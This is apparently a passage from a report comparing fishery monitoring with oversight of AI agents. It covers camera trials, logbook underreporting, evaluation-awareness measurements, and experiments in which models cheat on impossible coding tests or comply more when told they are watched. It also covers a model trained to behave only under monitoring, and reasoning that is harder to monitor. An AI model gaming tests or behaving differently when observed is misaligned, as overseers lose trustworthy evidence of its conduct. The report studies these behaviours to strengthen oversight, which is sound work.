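| Claude Opus 4.6 | *EvalDetectBench* | Asking | AUROC 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | *EvalDetectBench* | Asking | AUROC 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | *EvalDetectBench* | Asking | AUROC 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Set-shifting test | Written reasoning | 0 of 35,095 passages |
| MiMo V2.5 | Set-shifting test | Written reasoning | 37 of 44,240 passages |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Explicit preference cues from users | Written reasoning | 5.6% of transcripts |
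| Olmo3-32B | MASK honesty test | Written output | 6.1% with at least a weak sign |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity | 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity | 36% of transcripts scored 6 or more |

The methods measure different things, so readers can't use the table to rank a Claude model against a Qwen model. The 43 per cent figure is the most relevant to current systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026 and is the same underlying model as the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

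### From recognising a test to acting on it

A skipper who sees an observer on deck may still fish as usual, and a model that recognises a test may likewise behave no differently. Anthropic's 43 per cent counts only cases where awareness shaped a choice, but it does not show whether the model became more careful or less. cheema complains that the system card gives neither the direction of the change nor its size. The complaint is fair, because a reader needs both to decide how far to discount the audits' results.

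To measure how evaluation cues affect an agent's behaviour, researchers have to vary the cues and count the agent's actions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that keep notes of what a user has authorised. Some instructions contained a general cue that this was an evaluation, and others contained a cue specifically about authorisation. With the specific cue, unauthorised actions fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points and legitimate ones rose by 1.3. The effects differed between models, so some models may have changed more than these near-zero averages.

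### What a notice of monitoring changes

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found a much larger effect with a notice of monitoring. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received 60 coding tasks, each with a visible test that expected a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, so the agent could pass only by cheating, usually with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. This makes violations easy to count from the test results.

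Sonnet cheated on 22 of the 60 tasks. Ghosh then ran the same tasks with one sentence added to the instructions.

| Added sentence, in substance | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

With the AI reviewer, Sonnet stopped cheating on 15 tasks and started cheating on one, a split that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.0005). The notices didn't noticeably harm honest work, as Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks whichever sentence it received. Ghosh had not registered the first comparison as a hypothesis in advance, but did register the later ones. In a repeat of the "recorded" condition, there were 6 cheats, compared with 24 without a notice.

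The sentence with the largest effect doesn't mention a monitor, so a notice might work mainly by reminding the agent that special-casing is wrong, rather than by making it expect to be caught. But "This session is recorded" contains no rule, and it still removed most of the cheating. Ghosh concludes that the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Ghosh also tested whether Sonnet would hide its cheating if given the chance. Sonnet received the "recorded" notice and an extra tool falsely described as private and unrecorded. It cheated on 4 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the notice, and did not use the private tool to write any of the 4 cheats. This result makes a return to the original cheating rate very unlikely, but the experiment had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a shift half that large. Sonnet may also have doubted that the tool was private.

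Other models and tasks gave weaker results. Ozer and Nti (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026) ran five models on 20 tasks that also contained a contradictory test. In half of the 600 runs, a notice said that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice was associated with 40 per cent lower odds of cheating, which would, for example, reduce a cheating rate of 60 per cent to about 47 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval ranged from 65 per cent lower odds to 2 per cent higher, and the result was not significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

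Two of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in that study, so a notice could not reduce their cheating. Sonnet had cheated on 22 of 60 tasks in Ghosh's study, but the tasks and instructions were different. Ghosh's agents could edit the tests, while the agents in this study could do so only by breaking an instruction. An operator therefore can't assume that an observer effect measured on someone else's tasks will hold on their own, even for the same model.

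In a follow-up with seven models, Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. None of the 280 runs involved cheating. Ozer and Nti planned this test after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory, but its result is consistent with Ghosh's finding that a clear rule can do more than a warning.

A notice can also backfire. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks there. Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Forbidden discussion was roughly twice as common in those teams. Perhaps the notice drew the agents' attention to the chat, or gave them someone to tell about the faulty tests. Either way, the result is a good reason for operators to test a notice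 before relying on it.

### Why good behaviour in tests can't settle the matter

Consider two agents. Agent A always follows the rules. Agent B follows them whenever it detects a test and breaks some of them otherwise. If B never fails to detect a test, both agents produce the same test results, *D*:

P(*D* | A) = P(*D* | B)

Bayes' rule gives the odds of A over B after seeing the results:

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × P(*D* | A) / P(*D* | B)

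The last fraction is 1, so the odds don't change. If you thought A was nine times as likely as B before the tests, you should still think so after a thousand clean results.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops a general version of this argument. A test can identify an agent's rules only if no other set of rules would produce the same distribution of results. When an agent can respond to signs of testing, many sets of rules may fit the results equally well. Tests can narrow the possibilities to those sets, but can't show which one the agent follows.

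The argument depends on three assumptions.

- The evidence consists only of what the agent does in a limited set of tests.
- The agent can detect something that distinguishes those tests from real use.
- An agent like B could exist.

Evidence for the third assumption comes from *Training Natural Schemers*, in which Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) produced a model that complied with company policies far more often when monitored than when unmonitored. This shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that the agents companies use today behave the same way.

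Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that tests are useless. They can reveal violations, and they rule out agents that would misbehave even in a test. The argument is also weaker when recognition is imperfect, because B then sometimes gives itself away. Suppose B mistakes 5 per cent of tests for real work and breaks a rule in 20 per cent of those. It will then break a rule in 1 per cent of tests, and its chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a violation is

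0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean record would favour A over B by about 20 to 1. If a newer version of B mistakes only 0.5 per cent of tests for real work, its chance of a clean record rises to 74 per cent, and the same 300 tests barely help distinguish it from A. Tests can therefore become much less useful from one model to the next, even if nobody changes them.

### Evidence from real use and from inside the model

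Sampling real work weakens the argument more directly. If auditors pick finished tasks at random from the action logs, the agent can't treat the audited ones differently, because nobody had chosen them while it was working. The evidence also comes from the conditions the operator wants to know about, though it has the usual limits of a sample.

A developer can't sample real use of a model it hasn't released, but it can take real conversations with an older model, remove the last replies and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that even when they replaced the last nine messages, the older model's style still affected whether other models judged the conversation to be a test. Replayed conversations are probably more realistic than invented ones, but a model might still notice that something is odd.

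Researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They can strengthen or weaken the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model acts differently. Several studies since 2025 have changed safety-related behaviour in this way. If an agent breaks more rules when researchers suppress this activity, its good behaviour in the original test may have depended on recognising the test.

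However, the intervention can damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed one model's activity too far, it returned empty responses. An increase in violations after the intervention might come from such damage, so researchers should also check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

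The day before, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave a similar warning about AI monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. For now, an operator should treat an internal readout as a reason to investigate a task, not as proof of what the agent believed.

### The same 400 tasks with and without a notice

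A fishery can't send a vessel on the same trip twice, so the three-trip method has to compare neighbouring trips. An AI operator can get much closer to a controlled experiment. Suppose it copies 400 tasks from its agent's past work and runs each twice from the same starting files. One run includes a truthful notice that a reviewer will check the action log, and the other doesn't. The operator randomises the order and clears the agent's memory between runs. Reviewers who don't know which runs had the notice then look for violations.

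| | Violation with notice | No violation with notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation without notice | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| No violation without notice | 4 | 372 | 376 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

The notice cut the violation rate from 6 to 2 per cent. To find out whether chance could explain this, the exact McNemar test uses only the 24 tasks on which the two runs differed. If the notice had no effect, each of those violations would be equally likely to fall in either run, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4, in either direction, is

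*p* = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0015

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the reduction. The 95 per cent range is about 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, so the effect could be modest or fairly large.

The notice may not have made the agent worse on the four tasks where it committed a violation only with the notice, because an agent can act differently each time it runs the same task. When Ghosh repeated 20 tasks without a notice, the number of cheats rose from 6 to 10. An operator could run each task several times with and without the notice to separate this variation from the notice's effect.

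The result also depends on how the reviewers find violations, because if the notice leads an agent to hide them better, the count will fall even if its conduct doesn't improve. Ghosh's tasks avoided this problem because passing the impossible test was the violation. On ordinary tasks, the operator could plant known violations in the logs and measure how many the reviewers catch.

A harder problem is that the operator controls the notice but not what the agent believes. Suppose the agent breaks a rule on 10 per cent of tasks when it believes nobody is watching and 2 per cent when it believes somebody is. The experiment's result then depends on how often the agent holds each belief.

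| Believes it is watched, without notice | Believes it is watched, with notice | Violations without notice | Violations with notice | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of runs | 100% of runs | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 50% | 100% | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| 50% | 75% | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% | none |

The second row matches the 400-task result, but the true gap between watched and unwatched behavior is twice the measured one. In the third row, the agent doubts the notice in a quarter of the runs, and the measured gap shrinks again. In the last row, the agent assumes that somebody is always watching, so the experiment finds no gap, even though the agent would break five times as many rules if it stopped assuming this.

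The operator can ask the agent afterwards whether it believed the notice, using a copy of the conversation so that the question can't affect the work. Comparing runs where the agent believed the notice with runs where it didn't could be misleading, though, because the agent may doubt the notice most often on strange or difficult tasks, where violations would be more common anyway.

Extra versions of the task can help explain why a notice works. One version could state the relevant rule without mentioning a monitor, as Ghosh's did. Another, described in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), tells agents that researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring the session. If that version reduces violations as much as a notice of monitoring does, the agent may be responding to the audience rather than to the chance of detection.

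The most useful check is an audit of real tasks. Suppose the agent finishes similar tasks without a notice, and auditors then choose 400 of them at random and find violations in 40. That is 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the experiment's runs without a notice. If the tasks and auditing methods are comparable, the agent probably behaved better in the experiment because it suspected a test, and the operator should use the higher figure.

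## Recording fishing with cameras and sensors

Auditors can pick finished work at random only if there is a record of all of it. On a fishing vessel, electronic monitoring can supply that record if the cameras and sensors run on every trip.

*Electronic monitoring in fisheries* (van Helmond, Mortensen and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest survey of these systems. It covers 100 trials and 12 full programmes worldwide and reviews 16 European trials in detail.

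### From the deck to the reviewer's screen

A typical vessel in the European trials carried four cameras. One pointed at the sorting belt and the discard chute, where unwanted fish go back to the sea. The others covered the deck or processing area, the hauling of the net, and the hoppers that hold the catch before sorting. Newer systems can use up to eight cameras, which reduces blind spots on large vessels.

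Sensors measure hydraulic pressure and the rotation of the drum that winds in the net. They show when the crew sets and hauls the gear, so a reviewer can go straight to the footage of the catch. They can also switch the cameras on and off, which saves storage and gives the crew some privacy between hauls. In one gillnet trial, recording began when the crew hauled the net and stopped after 40 minutes, because the crews processed the catch quickly. English and Danish trawlers recorded from when the net first entered the water until they returned to port. Recording continuously produces far more footage but leaves no obvious time to discard fish off camera.

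The position receiver usually records a location every 10 seconds, while the VMS units that EU law requires typically report every half-hour to two hours. One Scottish vessel fished with a seine net, which leaves a triangular track. The 10-second positions showed the triangles, but the VMS data underestimated the area fished. In a German trial, the sensors also showed that skippers had logged inaccurate towing times. One skipper logged a longer time than the sensors recorded on 96 per cent of hauls in 2012, while another logged a shorter time on 84 per cent.

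All the European trials began by storing data on removable hard drives, which inspectors, researchers or the fishers themselves replaced. Encryption can protect the data on its way to the reviewers. Denmark later sent its footage over the mobile network instead, which reduced the cost of transferring data to about €100 per vessel per year. It also ended the problem of damaged and lost drives, through which the trial had lost 1.2 per cent of its footage.

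On shore, software shows the camera views, positions and sensor readings on one timeline. Reviewers looking for porpoises can watch the whole recording at 10 to 12 times normal speed, but identifying fish takes much longer. Scottish analysts spent three months trying to identify every fish and invertebrate that one trawler discarded during a week-long trip. Most trials that measured catches therefore used audit review, in which reviewers compare a random part of the recording, usually 10 to 20 per cent, with the skipper's figures.

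Reviewers also have to turn pictures into weights. In some trials, crews showed the camera full baskets of discards, and reviewers counted each basket as 22 to 25 kg. In others, reviewers judged a fish's length against a marked tape beside the belt and applied a formula. For cod, van Helmond (2022), in *Electronic Monitoring in Fisheries*, used

weight in grams = 0.020475 × (length in centimetres)^2.8571

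A cod 50 cm long weighs about 1.46 kg by this formula. If the reviewer reads its length as 55 cm, the result is 1.92 kg, so a 10 per cent error in length becomes a 31 per cent error in weight.

### What cameras record well

Of the nine European studies that assessed whether cameras work as a monitoring tool, eight found that they do and one was inconclusive. These results call for some caution because the review was written partly by people who ran the trials and by an employee of the company whose equipment all the trials used at first. The results of some trials elsewhere in the world may also never have been published. The detailed findings are more useful because they show which catches the cameras record well and which they don't.

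Cameras work best with large animals and with fish that come aboard one at a time, as they do on hooks. In a Danish trial on six gillnet vessels in 2010 and 2011, cameras were more reliable than logbooks for counting harbour porpoises. Many carcasses fell out of the net as it left the water, so fishers working on deck never saw them. A camera pointed only at the sorting table would have missed them too, and the researchers recommend aiming one at the place where the net leaves the water.

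### Cod quotas in Denmark and Scotland

In 2008, Denmark and Scotland began trials in which every cod a vessel caught, including fish too small to land, counted against its quota. Participants received extra quota in return. The Danish trial ran until 2016 with between 6 and 27 vessels at a time. For most of that period, crews sorted discarded cod into baskets and showed them to a camera, and reviewers checked at least 10 per cent of hauls.

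The reviewers' discard estimates often differed from the fishers' by less than 5 kg per haul. Neither set was consistently higher, and agreement improved over time. But a 5 kg difference matters much more on a haul with 5 kg of discards than on one with 100 kg, so this figure alone doesn't show how accurate the cameras were.

A later Danish project with 14 vessels in 2014 and 2015 compared video estimates with estimates from onboard observers. The video reviewers underestimated discards of smaller fish by 32 per cent.

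Denmark's camera vessels also landed a larger proportion of small cod than other vessels. Van Helmond takes this as a sign that the others were illegally throwing back small but legal-sized cod to save quota for more valuable fish. That is plausible, but the camera vessels also had extra quota, which gave them less reason to throw small cod back.

Scotland's full scheme ran from 2009 to 2016 with an average of 25 vessels a year, and it always had more applicants than places. Participants could enter some areas that were closed to protect young cod. Reviewers sampled 20 per cent of hauls and estimated discards directly from the belt, so crews could work as usual. Fish were often partly hidden under other fish or waste, so the researchers developed a way to estimate length from the visible parts.

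The Danish baskets made reviewing easier but meant more lifting for the crew, who complained that the baskets were heavy and took up deck space. The Scottish method spared the crew this work but made reviewing harder.

### Small fish on a crowded belt

The Dutch trials tested cameras in harder conditions. Dutch bottom trawlers bring up several species at once, mixed with crabs, sea stars and debris, and cod is usually a small part of the catch. Eleven vessels made 1,610 trips between 2012 and 2014, but only about 46 per cent of the trips could be used, mainly because recordings or logbooks were missing. Dirty lenses made a quarter of the fishing days on those trips unusable. Van Helmond compared video and logbook estimates for 121 hauls chosen at random from the remaining days.

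The video and logbook estimates did not differ on average, but about 65 per cent of individual pairs differed by more than 30 per cent. Managers and industry advisers in a Canadian hook-and-line fishery had considered a 30 per cent error too large for their purposes. For catches below roughly 10 kg in fine-meshed nets, the correlation between video and logbook was 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. For larger catches, it was 0.60 with fine mesh and 0.80 with coarse mesh. Reviewers had trouble picking out a few cod among many similar fish, such as whiting and bib.

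The correlation for small catches is low partly because the study separated them from large ones. Catches vary less within each group, which lowers the correlation even if the errors stay the same. The logbooks may also have been wrong, since crews on the smaller vessels estimated weights by eye. The trial therefore shows that video and logbooks often disagree about small catches of cod, but not which was more accurate.

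A second Dutch trial covered sole, a valuable flatfish with a minimum landing size of 24 cm. Two trawlers carried six cameras each, one for 35 weeks and the other for 42. Crews weighed the sole and counted the undersized ones, and on some hauls they also laid the undersized fish out on the belt for the camera after sorting.

| Sole | Hauls compared | Correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
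| 24 cm or longer, normal sorting (weight) | 45 | 0.65 | Not significant |
| Under 24 cm, normal sorting (number) | 39 | 0.54 | Logbook 2.2 times as high |
| Under 24 cm, laid out for the camera (number) | 17 | 0.98 | Not significant |

Reviewers can count fish more easily when the crew lays them out clearly. But the crew supplied both the logbook figure and the fish on display, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that they displayed every fish. A dishonest crew could leave the same fish out of both. A regulator who relies on displays therefore still needs a camera over the discard chute and someone to check its footage.

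Laying out one species took an average of 2.7 minutes per haul. On a trip with 31 hauls, doing this for nine species would take about 12.5 hours. Van Helmond similarly expects that displaying every species EU rules require crews to land would take more than 12 hours per trip. Even with clear footage, reviewers couldn't tell a 23 cm sole from a 24 cm one, so they depended on the crew to separate legal fish from undersized ones.

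### Lost footage

Most of these problems arise even when the picture is clear. But scales, slime and water often cover the lens, because a camera has to be close to the belt to show species and ceilings on fishing vessels are low. Crew members also block the view, sometimes just by reaching for a fish.

The amount of lost footage varied widely between trials. In the Danish cod trial, something blocked the camera's view in 4.2 per cent of the catch processing chosen for review, and blurry images affected another 2 per cent of the footage. In the Dutch sole trial, technical failures, poor images and missing video ruled out 21 per cent of trips. For one set of English trials, van Helmond and colleagues attribute losses of up to 48 per cent to poor cleaning or maintenance. These percentages can't be used to rank the countries because the trials calculated them in different ways.

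Lost footage can also bias the results. If the muddiest hauls have the most discards and spatter the lenses most, the remaining footage will understate discards. An agency should check whether hauls with unusable footage differ from the others in location, duration or landed catch. It also needs a rule for what happens when a view is blocked, because otherwise a skipper with something to hide has a reason not to clean the lens.

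Many of these problems can be fixed. Errors in the Danish trial fell steadily as crews and reviewers gained experience, and large programmes elsewhere have kept cameras working on hundreds of vessels.

### Why successful trials ended

By 2022, seven European countries had run 26 pilot studies, and none had become a full programme. Van Helmond gives several reasons. Most trials had no plan for what would follow if they succeeded. Government agencies lacked both the people to review the video and the computer systems to store it. Denmark's programme ended after a new government came in with a different view of fisheries management.

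Cost was another obstacle. A system cost €9,000 to €10,000 to buy and install, lasted three to five years, and typically cost €4,000 to €7,000 a year to run. One estimate for all 396 Danish vessels longer than 12 metres was €3.3 million to start and €1.7 million a year after that. Over five years, this comes to about €6,000 per vessel per year.

Cameras may be much cheaper than putting an observer on every trip, but European observers usually cover less than 1 per cent of fishing. Cameras would therefore add to the monitoring budget instead of replacing a large expense. Van Helmond and colleagues also found no cost analysis based on a large programme, so the savings they expected were still unproven in 2019.

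The rewards that attracted volunteers were also hard to extend to a whole fleet. Under a 2010 EU rule, each participating vessel could receive up to 30 per cent more cod quota, but the combined extra quota could not exceed 5 per cent of the country's total quota. If every participant received the full bonus, participants could hold at most a sixth of the national quota, since 30 per cent of a sixth is 5 per cent. A country that wanted cameras on every vessel would have had to offer a much smaller bonus or find another reward.

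The bonus also helped larger vessels more than smaller ones. In the Dutch cod trial, larger vessels more than doubled their cod landings and avoided undersized cod, while smaller ones fished much as before. Interviews suggested that owners of larger vessels had more money to adapt.

Nine of the 12 full programmes in the review were in the United States and Canada, where fishers often had a stronger reason to accept cameras. Many were required to have some form of monitoring and to pay at least part of its cost. With a camera, they didn't have to feed an observer or wait for one to reach the port.

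The first programme began in British Columbia's crab fishery in 1999. The industry supported it because crabbers wanted to stop thieves from emptying their traps. Each trap's buoy carried an electronic tag, which the crew scanned when hauling in the trap. If the tag belonged to another vessel, the system had video of the theft.

In 2018, Spanish tuna companies also introduced cameras voluntarily. An industry body required companies in its scheme to buy only from large vessels with 100 per cent observer coverage, and piracy made it dangerous to send observers to some fishing grounds.

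### The fishers' case against cameras

Fishers' strongest objections concern privacy and trust as well as money. Crews live on their vessels for days at a time, so a camera films them in a place they regard as private as well as at work. Many call it "Big Brother" and believe it shows that the government thinks they are dishonest. They also worry that a clip of a dead dolphin could make a whole fleet look careless, that someone could manipulate the video, and that inspectors could use it to look for breaches of safety rules.

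Fishers also object that cameras would enforce a rule many of them find unworkable. The EU's landing obligation, phased in from 2015 to 2019, requires vessels to land fish they once threw back and count them against quota. As on the US West Coast, an honest crew may have to stop fishing when its quota for one scarce species runs out, while a crew without a camera can discard that "choke species" and carry on. Fishers argue that monitoring only some vessels would punish those that comply, especially when boats from other countries fish alongside them.

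Van Helmond calls the privacy objection unjustified because trials have kept their video secure. Good security helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't address the worry about being filmed all day, which van Helmond accepts as plausible under the landing obligation. Switching cameras off between hauls and limiting who can watch the footage would address more of the objection, though switching them off would leave more time unrecorded.

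Fishers' opinions of cameras may change once they have used them. In a Danish survey, 58 per cent of fishers who had used cameras were positive about them, while 90 per cent of those who hadn't were opposed. But the camera users had volunteered, and most had received extra quota, so they may have been more favourable from the start. The survey can't show how a fleet would react if the government made cameras compulsory.

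### Where cameras are compulsory

The EU did not require cameras at the time of these trials, but it adopted a requirement when it revised its fisheries control law in 2023. From January 2028, the law requires electronic monitoring on vessels of 18 metres or longer that pose a high risk of breaking the landing obligation. Smaller vessels are exempt, so the complaint about unequal treatment will probably continue.

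England has taken a more gradual approach. In 2024 the government announced that it would begin by putting cameras on volunteers' boats in a few priority fisheries and make them compulsory there once it was satisfied that the systems worked.

New Zealand has moved faster. In 2023 it began extending compulsory cameras across much of its inshore fleet, under regulations from 2017. In 2025 the government proposed exempting the footage from public information requests. The exemption would ease fishers' fears about publicity but make it harder for outsiders to check how well the ministry uses the recordings.

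### How well software counts fish

If software could identify and count discards, agencies could check far more footage without hiring more reviewers. In *CatchMonitor* (2026), French, Mackiewicz and colleagues tested such a system on footage from six working trawlers.

The software outlines each fish in a video frame and follows it along the belt so that it counts the fish only once. It records a discard when at least a third of the fish has passed over the edge of the belt and the fish has appeared in at least six frames. A second model identifies the species from up to 50 images of the same fish. The researchers trained this model on both expert-labelled and unlabelled images. For an unlabelled image, they trained it to identify the same species in a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered one.

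This training raised average species accuracy from 44.4 to 53.8 per cent. The average gives every species equal weight, so poor results for rare species pull it down. On the test videos, the software counted 18,537 discards, 42 per cent more than the analysts' average of 13,033. Only about 7,500 of the software's discards matched the analysts' records in both species and position on the belt. The analysts' records are an imperfect standard because the analysts disagreed with one another.

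| Species | Analysts' average count | Software's count | Software's fish that matched the analysts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnard | 3,724 | 3,170 | 66% |
| Plaice | 835 | 763 | 65% |
| Dogfish | 300 | 316 | 49% |
| Norway pout | 118 | 1,790 | 5% |
| Cod | 2 | 136 | under 1% |
| Crab | 412 | 0 | none |

Fewer than half of the individual dogfish matched, and the total looks very accurate only because missed fish and false detections largely cancelled out. The software found no crabs because its training images didn't include any. Its cod count would be useless for enforcing a quota. Norway pout and fish that the software couldn't identify account for about 80 per cent of the overall excess, so better training on a few categories might improve the total considerably.

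The footage came from real working conditions, with spatter on the camera's dome and crew members reaching across the belt. The tracker often made mistakes with fish that the crew picked up and gutted. These mistakes had little effect on the discard count, since those fish rarely went over the edge, but they would be a serious problem for a system that had to count the whole catch.

Thilakarathna, Avsar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Visual Re-Identification of Fish using Fine-Grained Classification for Electronic Monitoring*, studied how to recognise an individual fish when it comes back into view, so that software doesn't count it twice. They used a public set of images that simulates a conveyor belt rather than taking photographs at sea. Given one image of a fish, their best model ranked another image of the same fish first for 85 of 94 test fish (90.4 per cent).

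In further tests, the model was right 95 per cent of the time when both pictures showed the same side of the fish, even if the fish in the second picture was touching others. Accuracy fell to 79 per cent when the second picture showed the other side of the fish, and to 72 per cent when that fish was also touching others. In almost all its mistakes, the model confused two fish of the same species. It was also given an accurate outline of every fish, which a working system would have to produce itself from footage affected by fogged lenses, heavy compression and debris.

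Van Helmond hopes that computers on vessels will eventually count the catch and send only the totals ashore. This would cut costs and spare crews from having strangers watch them. But if the system deleted the video, nobody could discover that a reported count of 136 cod should have been about two. Until the software is much more accurate, it would be better used to find footage for people to review. They would also review a random sample of the rest to see what the software misses.

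### What this means for an agent's action log

An operator can log every tool call and still miss the act that matters. If an agent uses a web browser to send a customer's file to the wrong person, the log may record only that the browser was open, much as a camera can film the whole deck except the discard chute. Before relying on a log, the operator should list the acts it needs to detect, carry out a harmless version of each and check whether a reviewer can find it. The log also needs protection from changes by the agent or the operator, and someone has to review at least a random sample of it.

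## Checking fishers' own reports against independent records

A logbook covers every haul, while observers and video reviewers see only some of them. Regulators check the logbook entries for those hauls to judge how far to trust the others. Crews may also report more carefully when they know somebody could compare their logbook with a recording.

### What Greenland's logbooks leave out

Greenland requires skippers to record the weight of discards from every haul, whether or not an observer is aboard. It bans most discarding of usable fish, so legal discards are mainly fish that the gear or crew has damaged. In *Fishery observers address arctic fishery discards*, Snyder and Erbaugh (2020) analysed logbook entries for 129,741 hauls by 213 vessels between January 2012 and May 2018.

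A simple comparison of observed and unobserved hauls could reflect a deployment effect, so Snyder and Erbaugh used exact matching. They kept an observed haul only if at least one unobserved haul had the same main species, gear, fishing area, year, vessel, licence owner, vessel nationality and quota nationality.

Suppose a trawler's logbook shows an average of 90 kg of discards on observed prawn hauls in one area in 2015, and 50 kg on the same trawler's unobserved prawn hauls there that year. The 40 kg difference can't come from the choice of vessel, gear or area. Matching hauls this way excludes a lot of data, and it left 24,160 observed hauls and 39,503 unobserved ones. Two other versions of the matching also used latitude and longitude to pair each observed haul with the nearest unobserved ones.

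Fishers logged 36.3 to 38.6 kg more discards per haul when an observer was aboard, depending on the version of the analysis. Without matching, the estimate for observed hauls would have been 6.5 to 8.8 kg higher, so uneven deployment of observers explains only a small part of the original difference. The results imply that logbooks for the whole fleet recorded about 58 per cent of the discards they should have.

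This conclusion assumes that crews didn't actually discard more fish when an observer was aboard. That seems reasonable, since a crew has less reason to discard illegally in front of a witness. The comparison may even understate how much crews leave out. For example, a crew might discard 100 kg when alone and record 50 kg, but discard 80 kg with an observer aboard and record it all. The recorded amounts would differ by 30 kg, although the crew left out 50 kg on the unobserved haul. Observers also tend to underestimate discards, so even the observed figures may be too low.

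Some of the missing fish may be due to honest mistakes. Snyder and Erbaugh note that crews sometimes estimate weights without a scale, and that a skipper with several other jobs may not record discards straight away. An observer has more time to record them properly. The data can't separate these causes from deliberate concealment.

The difference was largest in the cod fishery, where observers covered only 12 per cent of hauls, and smallest for the more valuable prawn and halibut. Snyder and Erbaugh had expected the opposite, because fishers should gain most from concealing discards of the most valuable fish. One possible explanation is that Greenland specifically bans throwing back small prawns to make room for larger ones, and the prawn fishery's sustainability label brings extra enforcement.

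### Errors that nobody can find in port

Studies of other fleets also found inaccurate logbooks. *Unreported bycatch in the New Zealand West Coast South Island hoki fishery* (Bremner, Johnstone and colleagues, 2009) used data from observed trawlers to predict the catches of unobserved trawlers. The unobserved vessels' reports differed significantly from the predictions, which Bremner and colleagues considered clear evidence of misreporting. Their method works only if the two groups fish in similar ways, so a deployment effect could explain part of the difference.

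*Quantification of “observer effect” in the United States Atlantic pelagic longline fishery*, by Morrell, Dettloff and colleagues, found that captains' and observers' records generally agreed for the species the fleet was trying to catch. For less valuable species and bycatch, the comparison suggested underreporting by a factor of 1.4 to 5.4. This pattern would be expected if checks in port keep reports of landed fish accurate but not reports of discards.

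Mistakes can also make a logbook figure too high. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found Hawaiian longline crews over-reported blue marlin because they confused them with striped marlin and spearfish. But confusion is a poor explanation for some other cases the paper cites. In an Australian sardine fishery, for example, fishers reported only 3.6 per cent of the dolphins that observers recorded in nets over the same period, and 1.9 per cent of the deaths.

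### Australia's logbooks before and after cameras

Australia put cameras on its eastern tuna longliners and southern shark gillnetters from July 2015. The fisheries authority aimed to compare the footage with the logbook for 10 per cent of each vessel's hauls, and sent the results to the fishers. The logbook rules stayed largely the same, so Emery and colleagues could compare fishers' reports from the six years before the cameras with those from the first two years after.

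They included only the 28 longliners and 16 gillnetters that fished in every year. For gillnetters, they used only trips in Bass Strait, because closures elsewhere had changed where vessels fished. The rates below are numbers of animals per 1,000 hooks for longliners and per 1,000 metres of net for gillnetters.

| Logbook entry | Before cameras | With cameras | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longline: target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 | No |
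| Longline: target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 | Yes |
| Longline: bycatch discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Longline: turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Longline: seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| Gillnet: gummy shark kept | 12.7 | 14.6 | No |
| Gillnet: gummy shark discarded | 0.07 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Gillnet: seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| Gillnet: dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | Yes |

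All the vessels in the comparison got cameras at about the same time, so there was no group without cameras to show what would have happened anyway. If more fish or warmer water had caused the increases, landings would probably have risen too, but they hardly changed. Turtles, seabirds and dolphins also breed too slowly for their numbers to increase six- to elevenfold in a couple of years. Emery and colleagues think better reporting is the most likely explanation, particularly for the longliners. The kept fish are good evidence for this, because inspectors could already check them in port, so cameras gave crews little new reason to report them accurately.

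The gillnet results also suggest that crews paid attention to what the authority cared about. The authority had told the industry that the cameras were mainly meant to improve reporting of dolphins and sea lions. Six months into the scheme, managers said they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards. Reports of dolphins and seals rose about tenfold, while reported discards of bycatch species didn't change significantly. For the first ten months, gillnetters only had to report the weight of their discards, so the discard counts for that period are partly estimates.

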